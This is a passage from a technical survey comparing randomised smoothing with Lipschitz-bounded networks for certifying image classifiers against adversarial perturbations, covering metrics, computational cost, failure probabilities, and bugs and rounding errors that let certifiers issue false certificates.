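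The same trick works for a Lipschitz-bounded network. Adding 1,000 to the score for "cat" leaves the Lipschitz constant at 1 and gives every picture a margin of about 1,000, and so a certified radius of about 707. No two CIFAR-10 pictures are more than 55 apart, so nearly all of that radius is meaningless, but all of it would be included in the ACR.

Their second objection concerns realistic classifiers. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) is steep near p = 1, so improvement on easy pictures raises ACR far more than improvement on hard ones. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, raising a picture's share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. This adds as much to ACR as raising another picture's share from zero to 76%, which would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Raising a share from 10% to 45% adds nothing to ACR.

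Sun and colleagues found this preference in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The newer methods gave more pictures shares near 100% than plain noise training did, but also gave more pictures shares near zero. At σ = 0.5, plain noise training had the lowest ACR, 0.56, and a method called CAT-RS had the highest, 0.76. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy and hard pictures influenced the network's weights. The average gradient from easy pictures was 0.45 times as large as that from hard ones under plain noise training, and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS.

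They also deliberately optimised for easy pictures. They took plain noise training, discarded the hard pictures partway through, sampled the easy ones more often, and chose noise that would push the share of correctly classified noisy copies of easy pictures still closer to 100%. This gave the highest ACR yet reported on CIFAR-10. A developer who used the same method for face recognition might get a high ACR from a system that never learned to recognise some people.

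On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Hedayatnia and colleagues report the best ACR to date, 2.886 at σ = 1.0. At radius 0.25, however, their best version certifies 95.4% of the digits, while the earlier methods MACER and SmoothMix both certify 99.0%. Their method certifies more digits than the others only at radii above 1.0.

Sun and colleagues recommend replacing ACR with the distribution across the test set of p_A, the share of an image's noisy copies that the base classifier gets right. For a given σ, certified accuracy at radius r is the proportion of images whose p_A is at least Φ(r/σ), before allowing for sampling error. Readers could therefore use the distribution to calculate certified accuracy at any radius, including the 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 used in papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks. The equivalent for a bounded network is the distribution of its margins.

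## The cost of training, prediction and certification

Randomised smoothing certifies more ImageNet images than any Lipschitz-bounded network, but it needs far more computation each time it is used. It can use existing models without any further training, but it typically runs the network about 100 times to make a prediction and 10,000 to 100,000 times to issue a certificate. A Lipschitz-bounded network uses most of its computation during training, and can then certify each prediction with almost no extra computation.

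### Certification

A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies an image in one forward pass. Brau and colleagues explain that for most layers, developers can compute the constrained weights once after training and store them, so the network runs as fast as an unconstrained one. SOC, Cayley and BRO layers, however, repeat some of the extra computation for every image.

LipNeXt's training speed gives a rough idea of how fast certification is. One training pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes the two-billion-parameter version 17.8 minutes on eight H100 chips, or about 150 images per second on each chip. Certification should be faster because it skips the backward pass. Even at 150 images per second, one chip could certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under six minutes.

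The table gives the time that smoothing takes to certify one picture.

| System | Hardware | Noisy copies | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 (Cohen and colleagues) | RTX 2080 Ti | 100,000 | 15 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | 2019 hardware | 100,000 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoising (Sun and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 10,000 | 14.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Multiscale (Sun and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 10,000 per round | 20.21 on average |
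| CIFAR-10, Dual Randomized Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 10,000 per stage | 22.58 |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | A100 | 100,000 | about 121 |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | A100 | 10,000 | about 470 |

The last two figures are calculations from the speeds that Carlini and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10, their diffusion model and vision transformer together process 825 noisy copies per second, so 100,000 copies take 121 seconds. On ImageNet, they report a latency of 1.5 seconds at a batch size of 32. If that is the time for the whole batch, 10,000 copies take nearly eight minutes.

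Certificates have become slower to compute since 2019 because the networks have grown. The ResNet-110 that Cohen and colleagues used classified about 6,700 noisy copies per second. Diffusion denoising processes 700 to 800 per second, even on much newer chips, because every copy goes through a diffusion model and a large transformer.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 test picture at one noise level takes 121 seconds on one A100, so certifying all 10,000 takes two weeks. The ImageNet validation set would take about nine months. Splitting the noisy copies of a picture across several chips reduces the wait but not the total computation.

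Dual Randomized Smoothing takes 60% longer than ordinary smoothing because it first runs a separate certification to choose the noise level. The network that chooses the level is small, but the noisy copies of the image it receives must also pass through the diffusion model. Multiscale takes 14 seconds per image if its first noise level yields a certificate and up to 42 seconds if it tries all three. Sun and colleagues point out that Dual Randomized Smoothing, their own method, takes the same time for every image.

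### Prediction without a certificate

A smoothed classifier can classify an image without computing a certified radius. Cohen and colleagues did this on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies of each image, which took 0.15 seconds per image, about 1/700 of the time needed for a certificate. At the speeds above, 100 copies with diffusion denoising would take about 0.12 seconds on CIFAR-10 and five seconds on ImageNet.

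Carlini and colleagues mention that as few as ten copies can be enough for a prediction. At the usual failure probability of 0.1%, however, the PREDICT procedure would abstain even if all ten votes agreed, because a fair coin lands the same way ten times in a row with a probability of 0.2%. It needs at least eleven copies.

Whether a deployed system needs a certificate for every query depends on how its operator uses the radius. Computing a certificate does not change how robust the smoothed classifier is. An operator who only wants to know how often attackers could change the system's answers can certify a sample of pictures once, before deployment, and then run only prediction, which takes less computation. The pictures the system receives after deployment must resemble the sample for this to work.

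A hospital system that refers a scan to a radiologist whenever the radius is below 0.5 needs to check every scan. An operator who has to justify individual decisions, or whose images may differ from the test set, also needs to check every image. If a yes-or-no check at a fixed radius is enough, Voráček's betting method would take about 0.6 seconds per image with diffusion denoising, based on its average of 531 noisy copies at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

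Near the edge of the certified radius, an attacker can make PREDICT abstain when it uses few noisy copies. In the cat example with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.16, an attack of size 1.1 can reduce the share of "cat" votes from 99% to 55%. The smoothed classifier's answer is still "cat", but PREDICT with 100 copies would abstain 99% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a comfortable lead. If we require the share to stay above 80%, the radius in this example is

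0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.8)) = 0.74.

Within that distance, 100 copies almost always produce an answer. An operator who plans to use cheap predictions should therefore quote the smaller radius.

A Lipschitz-bounded network doesn't present this choice, because the pass that produces the answer also produces the margin.

### Training

Diffusion denoising needs no training if a suitable diffusion model and classifier already exist. Carlini and colleagues describe fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images as negligible compared with the original training of the two models. That original training still took compute, but people also use both models for other purposes.

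Other forms of smoothing require more training computation. Training on noisy images takes one ordinary training run per noise level. With eight noisy copies and ten attack steps, SmoothAdv takes 88 forward and backward passes per image at each update, instead of one.

The most time-consuming step in Dual Randomized Smoothing is finding which noise level suits each training image. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, three noise levels and 100 noisy copies at each level, this takes 15 million runs of the network, or about six hours at the speed Sun and colleagues measured on an RTX 4090. With the 10,000 copies they use for certification, it would take 24 days. They found that using 100 copies, or a fifth of the training images, gave nearly the same accuracy.

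Developers of a Lipschitz-bounded network normally have to train it from scratch, and the constraint makes each step slower. Earlier designs lost time in three ways:

- **Fourier transforms.** After every update, BRONet has to make the matrix for each spatial frequency orthogonal again. For a 32 by 32 feature map, this means 544 matrices per convolution once symmetry has removed the duplicates. The transforms also produce complex numbers, which are pairs of ordinary numbers.
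- **Power iteration.** LiResNet estimates each block's spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the block's matrix and then by its transpose. The vector's growth per round approaches the square of the norm. Training repeats this for every block and includes the result in the loss.
- **High precision.** Modern chips are fastest with 16-bit numbers. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet's calculations sometimes overflowed in a 16-bit format, so they trained it with 32 bits. BRONet's complex numbers take 64 bits each.

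LipNeXt updates its matrices directly and uses shifts, so it avoids all three and trains with 16-bit numbers. Hu and colleagues timed one pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 chips.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The largest network was trained on two such machines, and its time was converted to the equivalent for one. The smaller LipNeXt has twelve times as many parameters as BRONet but takes 15% less time. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference comes from the architecture and how much from the 16-bit numbers.

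Training the largest LipNeXt for 100 passes would take about 30 hours on one machine, or 240 chip-hours. In that many chip-hours, diffusion denoising could certify about 1,800 ImageNet pictures or make about 180,000 predictions without certificates. The smoothing times are for the older A100, so both numbers would be higher on equal hardware. Even so, a service that certifies every query would soon use more compute for smoothing than for training a bounded network, though smoothing would also certify far more of the pictures.

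*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert, 2024) was the main guide to these computational requirements before LipNeXt. It compared the available layers on memory, speed and certified accuracy, and found that those with a residual term, such as CPL and SLL, performed better. It also predates BRONet, but Brau and colleagues still refer readers to it for choosing a layer.

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained the same architecture with and without Lipschitz-bounded layers. The bounded version took 2.36 times as long per training step with batches of 30 images, but only 1.09 times as long with batches of 100. They explain that the layers recompute their weights once per step, regardless of batch size.

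That explanation accounts for only part of the improvement. A fixed overhead would add the same time to every step, but the bounded layers added 0.11 seconds with 30 pictures and only 0.02 seconds with 100. If they had still added 0.11 seconds, the larger batch would have taken about 1.43 times as long as it did without them. The constraint clearly adds less time with large batches, but the 9% overhead may not hold for other networks.

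### Both certificates on the same network

Comparisons of running time usually involve two different networks, so they reflect both the time certification takes and the quality of the classifier. Massena and colleagues also computed both certificates for a single network. Their task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of an image.

They wanted to certify the pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that stay correctly labelled under any attack of size ε. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own radius. To change several pixels at once, an attacker has to move the scores of all of them, and the Lipschitz bound limits the total movement. The attacker can change a set of pixels only if

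(sum of their squared radii) ≤ ε².

The worst case is therefore easy to compute by sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squares of the radii, smallest first, until the sum exceeds ε². If four pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09, and ε is 0.1, the attacker could change any one of them but at most three together, because the four squares add up to 0.0131 and the limit is 0.01. The calculation adds almost nothing to the time of the forward pass. Its result is pessimistic, because it assumes that the attacker can produce any change in the scores that the bound allows.

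For smoothing, Massena and colleagues used SegCertify, a 2021 method by Fischer, Baader and Vechev. It runs the network on noisy copies of the image and tests the vote at each pixel, with a correction that limits the chance of even one false certificate anywhere in the image. It gives no label to pixels with unclear votes, and Massena and colleagues counted these pixels as errors.

The main test compared SegCertify with the Lipschitz bound on the same Lipschitz-bounded network, using 128 by 128 pictures of pets and ε = 0.1. Even with the best of seven noise levels chosen for each sample size, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to certify a higher pixel accuracy than the Lipschitz bound, and this made SegCertify about 2,000 times slower.

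On a network designed for a Lipschitz certificate, smoothing can certify more than the Lipschitz bound, but only with a great deal of computation. The number of copies probably overstates what smoothing needs in practice, since people using smoothing would choose a different network. SegCertify also has to certify each pixel against the full attack, whereas the Lipschitz method takes into account that the attacker must divide the budget among pixels. The Lipschitz method doesn't have this advantage in image classification, so the factor of 2,000 doesn't apply there.

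A second test smoothed a separate, unconstrained network trained on noisy images. The images were street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from the Cityscapes dataset.

| Attack size | Method | Forward passes | Certified pixel accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 |
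| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 |

Here smoothing needs only 80 to 120 noisy copies to outperform the Lipschitz bound, and at the larger attack size it leads by more than seven points. Massena and colleagues conclude that smoothing takes about 600 times as long to match their method.

Going from 60 to 120 passes through the network added only three seconds, so most of each minute must go to the statistical tests on a million pixels. With 120 copies, a pixel's vote count can take only 121 values, so a program could compute the test result for each value once and then look it up. The gap would then be closer to a factor of 100. SegCertify would still be too slow for a car's camera, which needs answers in a fraction of a second.

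Some of the fast certificates are also weaker than their pixel accuracy suggests. For people in the street scenes, Massena and colleagues certified the intersection over union (the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area). It is 47.4% without an attack, but the certified minimum at ε = 0.1 is only 3.8%. In a test on finding polyps in endoscopy pictures, the network took 0.05 seconds per picture, but at ε = 0.1 the certificate could not rule out an attack that hides 61% of the polyp pixels. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing with many samples or a diffusion model gives stronger results, and place the two families at opposite ends of a trade-off between computing time and performance.

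### Certificates for edited text

Certificates for text count edits, because an attacker cannot change a text by a small Euclidean distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, a text classifier with a known limit on how much each character edit can change the margin. If the margin is 1.0 and one edit can lower it by at most 0.4, no two edits can change the answer. As with images, the certificate is deterministic and takes one forward pass. But developers have to know such a limit for the whole network, which restricts how they can build it.

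Smoothing for text replaces Gaussian noise with random deletions. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives a certificate of this kind. Suppose the system deletes each unit of the text with a probability of 90%, and an attacker substitutes r units. With a probability of 0.9^r, the system deletes all the substituted units, and the attack has no effect. The vote for any class can therefore change by at most

1 − 0.9^r.

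Five substitutions can lower a class's share of the vote by at most 41 percentage points, so a class with 95% would keep at least 54%, still a majority. With six substitutions the guaranteed share falls to 48%, so the certificate covers at most five. *CERT-ED* proves that substitutions are the worst case, so the same limit applies to insertions and deletions. Deleting more of the text would extend the certificate to more edits, but would leave less text to classify.

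Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare their method with RS-Del, an earlier smoothing method based on deletions, and point to the same differences as for images. RS-Del needs many shortened copies of each text, and its certificate is probabilistic and covers only the smoothed classifier.

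## How far each guarantee can be relied on

Papers usually call the certificates of Lipschitz-bounded networks absolute and those of smoothing probabilistic, which is correct for the two theorems. Hu and colleagues conclude that even a failure rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical use. But a deployed system also relies on a program, and programs for both families have issued false certificates for reasons unrelated to sampling.

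### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability α is the chance that the random noise drawn by CERTIFY, the sampling procedure, gives too high a lower bound on the vote for one picture, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the bound is correct, the theorem guarantees that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction, so trying many perturbations doesn't help an attacker.

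If an operator runs CERTIFY on 10,000 pictures with α = 0.001 and gets a certificate for each, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10. Leino and colleagues argue that users should expect some in any test set of thousands. The real number is probably lower, because a wrong bound is usually only slightly off. In the cat example, with σ = 0.5, a 99% share and 100,000 noisy copies, CERTIFY overstates the provable radius by 0.5% or more in only about one run in 40,000. Even then, the certificate is false only if an adversarial example lies in the thin shell between the provable radius and the overstated one.

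An attacker who can submit many pictures gets many runs, so the operator should choose α with the number of queries in mind. To keep the chance of even one false certificate in a million queries below 1%, α has to be 10⁻⁸. This costs less than one might expect. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, use a simple bound that subtracts

√(ln(1/α) / 2n)

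from the observed share, where n is the number of noisy copies. For the same allowance, n must grow in proportion to ln(1/α). Going from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore doubles the number of copies, and 10⁻⁸ takes 2.7 times as many. The table instead keeps n at 100,000 and uses the tighter Clopper-Pearson bound.

| α | Most false certificates to expect in 10,000 runs | Radius with 99,000 "cat" votes | Radius if unanimous |
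|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1.145 | 1.91 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1.135 | 1.82 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00001 | 1.128 | 1.77 |

Making the failure rate α a million times smaller shortens the cat picture's radius by less than 2%. Hu and colleagues write that a lower failure rate would take significantly more noisy copies, but the increase is small compared with the thousands that smoothing already needs. They correctly note that α can never be zero, but an application that cannot accept a one-in-a-billion risk from sampling would also have to rule out programming and rounding errors, which affect Lipschitz-bounded networks too.

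The failure probability also depends on easily overlooked conditions. For example, Voráček and Hein point out that the base classifier's answer must not depend on earlier queries. A classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards would get excellent but worthless certificates.

### Forced abstention

A smoothing certificate applies to the true majority vote, but the user sees only a sampled estimate of it. An attack just inside Cohen and colleagues' certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that the prediction procedure abstains.

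In the cat example, the certified radius is 1.16. With 100 noisy copies, an attack of size 0.94 can, in the worst case, make the procedure abstain about half the time. The attack has to reach 1.10 with 1,000 copies and 1.14 with 10,000. More copies narrow the gap between these sizes and the certified radius but never close it. The attacker still cannot obtain a wrong answer, except with probability α, but can stop the system from answering, which may be harmful enough if the system reads road signs.

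Lipschitz-bounded networks have a similar weakness if the operator withholds answers with small certificates, as GloRo does with its extra class. In both families, a perturbation can shrink the certified radius by up to its own length. If a hospital refers every scan with a radius below 0.5 to a radiologist, an attacker who changes a scan with a radius of 0.6 by just over 0.1 may be able to force its referral. However, a Lipschitz-bounded network always has an answer available, and the operator can decide whether to use it.

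### Estimating a norm from below

A Lipschitz certificate requires no noise sampling, but its reliability depends on the constant L in its denominator. GloRo and LiResNet compute L from the spectral norms of their layers, which they estimate by power iteration. Each round multiplies a trial vector v by the weight matrix M and then by M's transpose, which turns v further towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M lengthens the final v.

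M cannot stretch any vector by more than its true norm, so power iteration approaches the norm from below, and an estimate that is too small makes the certificate too large. Suppose M multiplies one coordinate by 2 and another by 1.9, and v starts as (1, 1). The estimate is 1.951 at first and 1.974 after five rounds, while the true norm is 2. Over 32 such layers, this 1.3% error would enlarge every certificate by 52%. If v starts at right angles to the direction M stretches most, power iteration in exact arithmetic never finds that direction.

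Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of M's, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and takes the square root n times. In the example, the estimate starts at 2.76 and reaches 2.001 after five rounds. If the iteration stops early, the certificates are still valid but smaller than necessary.

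### Flaws in GloRo's code and a verified replacement

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in GloRo's published code, the most serious in its power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before rescaling the vector. When the weights are small, the true length can be less than 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks every round and the code underestimates the norm.

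Tobler and colleagues exploited a flaw in GloRo's certification code, using an MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which hardly changes what the network computes. The code then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Anyone could publish such a network as robust, and buyers who checked it with GloRo's code would see the false claim confirmed.

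The code also mishandles ties. When computing the score of the extra class, it leaves out every class whose score equals the winner's, instead of only the winner. If all scores are equal, the picture gets a certificate at any radius, even though it lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who has the weights can search for such pictures. The last flaw is a rounding error that occurs with weights of around 10⁻³⁸, where the code computes a Lipschitz constant of zero and certifies everything.

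Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification. The replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra without proof. On a robustly trained MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than GloRo's code. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, it certified 46.12%, 0.30 points fewer. Power iteration therefore seems to have inflated few certificates in honestly trained networks, and the main danger is an untrustworthy supplier.

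The verified program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of just 57.7%. Computing that network's norms took 19 hours, although each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

### When rounding breaks the proof

Even the verified certifier assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited this rounding in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. They moved an input almost exactly the certified distance towards the decision boundary, then tried neighbouring floating-point values until the network's answer changed.

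The attack succeeded more than half the time on random linear classifiers, whose certificates are exact in theory, and up to 15% of the time on an MNIST network with certificates from a formal verifier. These figures include any perturbation whose length, as rounded by the computer, is within the radius. When Jin and colleagues required the true length to be within the radius, the attack still worked, but less often. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed lower and upper limits for each number. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a safe alternative, because the error depends on the model and the data.

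A deeper problem with smoothing is that its proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of neighbouring images, which Voráček and Hein showed rounding can destroy. Their smallest example is a base classifier for a single pixel value. It subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the original number. Noisy copies of 210/255 pass essentially every time, because adding the noise has already rounded away the digits that the subtraction and addition would lose. Noisy copies of 0 pass 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, or 1.9 with the Clopper-Pearson bound, but the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is 0.82 away.

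These traces accumulate over the thousands of values in a whole picture. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, Voráček and Hein found a neighbour that differs by at most two levels in any value. A noisy copy of the first picture has at most about a two-in-ten-million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. Voráček and Hein also built a classifier for a two-class version of the task that had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, even though each of those pictures has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside an ordinary one to pass a certification test on pictures it had seen in advance.

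The repair rounds each noisy copy to whole pixel levels before the base classifier sees it. It also avoids errors in the Gaussian noise generator by drawing the rounded values directly, using random integers and precisely computed probabilities. The radius theorem then applies to a base classifier that includes the rounding step. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius drops to the correct value of 0.6.

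For a CIFAR-10 network, the repaired procedure's certified accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the standard procedure's at every radius tested. Rounding therefore probably had little effect on published results for honestly built classifiers. The repaired procedure took 9.87 seconds per picture, compared with 9.82 for the standard one, but only because it reused one stored set of noise for all pictures. With fresh noise for each picture, it took 31.7 seconds. When noise is reused, each certificate on a fixed test set still fails with probability at most α, but many could fail together. In a deployed system, an attacker who obtained the stored noise could design a picture to exploit it, and α would no longer limit the probability of failure.

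Voráček and Hein expected rounding errors to be very small in Lipschitz-bounded networks, since the layers cannot magnify them much. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the networks from the verified certifier. The floating-point version of a network is not Lipschitz, since rounding can make the outputs of two nearly identical inputs differ by an amount that does not shrink as the inputs get closer. Murray found pairs of inputs that refute the verified certificates at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, but found no counterexamples at the usual radii when searching the certified test images.

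An attacker who can set the network's weights can make some certificates false. Murray added one million to every value in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors outweigh the small differences that decide the class. Clean accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of them. Similar changes broke 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

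Murray's own certifier allows for rounding. It issues a certificate at radius ε only if, for every rival class,

(lead over the rival) − L′ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where L′ is the Lipschitz constant of that lead. E₁ limits the rounding error at the picture itself, and E₂ limits it everywhere within distance ε. Running the network on the picture again with 64-bit numbers gives measurements that tighten both limits. The table shows the share of test images with a certificate, whether or not the answer is correct.

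| Dataset | Radius | Assuming real numbers | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The allowance grows with the length of the pixel vector, which averages about 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST. The two networks have the same architecture, so size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier attacks and computed the CIFAR-10 norms in 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

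### Orthogonality in low precision

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Its optimiser resets the matrices to exactly orthogonal ones after each pass through the data, so the certificate depends on the precision of the finished matrices, not on errors from earlier in training. A rotation with entries 0.6 and 0.8 is orthogonal, but bfloat16 stores these entries as 0.6016 and 0.8008, and the stored matrix lengthens every vector by 0.16%. If all 64 matrices that a 32-block LipNeXt applies in sequence did this, the true Lipschitz bound would be about 1.1, and certificates that assume 1 would be 10% too large.

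Developers can avoid this by storing the final weights with more digits, or by computing an upper bound on each stored matrix's norm and using the product of these bounds as L. Neither step covers rounding while the network runs. Murray's certifier certifies nothing in float16, which is more precise than bfloat16. Modern chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, a case that Murray leaves to future work.

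Even with 32-bit numbers throughout, Murray's worst-case formula would probably give too large an error bound to be useful for LipNeXt. For a typical orthogonal matrix of width 4,096, it allows an error of about 1.2% of the length of the vector passing through. For a mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this error is about 2.4 per layer, whereas certifying a radius of 0.14 requires a margin of only 0.2. Actual rounding errors mostly cancel and are far smaller, so LipNeXt's certificates may well be correct. But nobody has proved this for the network as it runs on a computer, so the guarantee is not absolute in the sense that Hu and colleagues demand of smoothing.

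### What neither certificate covers

A certificate from either family shows that an answer is stable, as Brau and colleagues stress, but stable mistakes can be common. The verified certifier issued certificates for 46.1% of CIFAR-10 test images, but only 36.0% of the images were both certified and correctly classified, so about 22% of the certificates were for wrong answers. The network misclassified about 60% of the images without a certificate, so a certificate was some evidence of a correct answer on this test set. The proof does not ensure that this holds elsewhere.

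The guarantees of both families also exclude changes that are large in l2 but hardly matter to a person. Brightening a 224 by 224 picture by ten levels out of 255 has an l2 size of 15.2, about five times the largest radius that smoothing papers usually report. In a CIFAR-sized picture with a black left half and a white right half, moving the dividing line sideways by one pixel changes 96 values by the full range, an l2 distance of 9.8. An attacker can use changes like these freely, and a slight camera movement produces them without any attacker.
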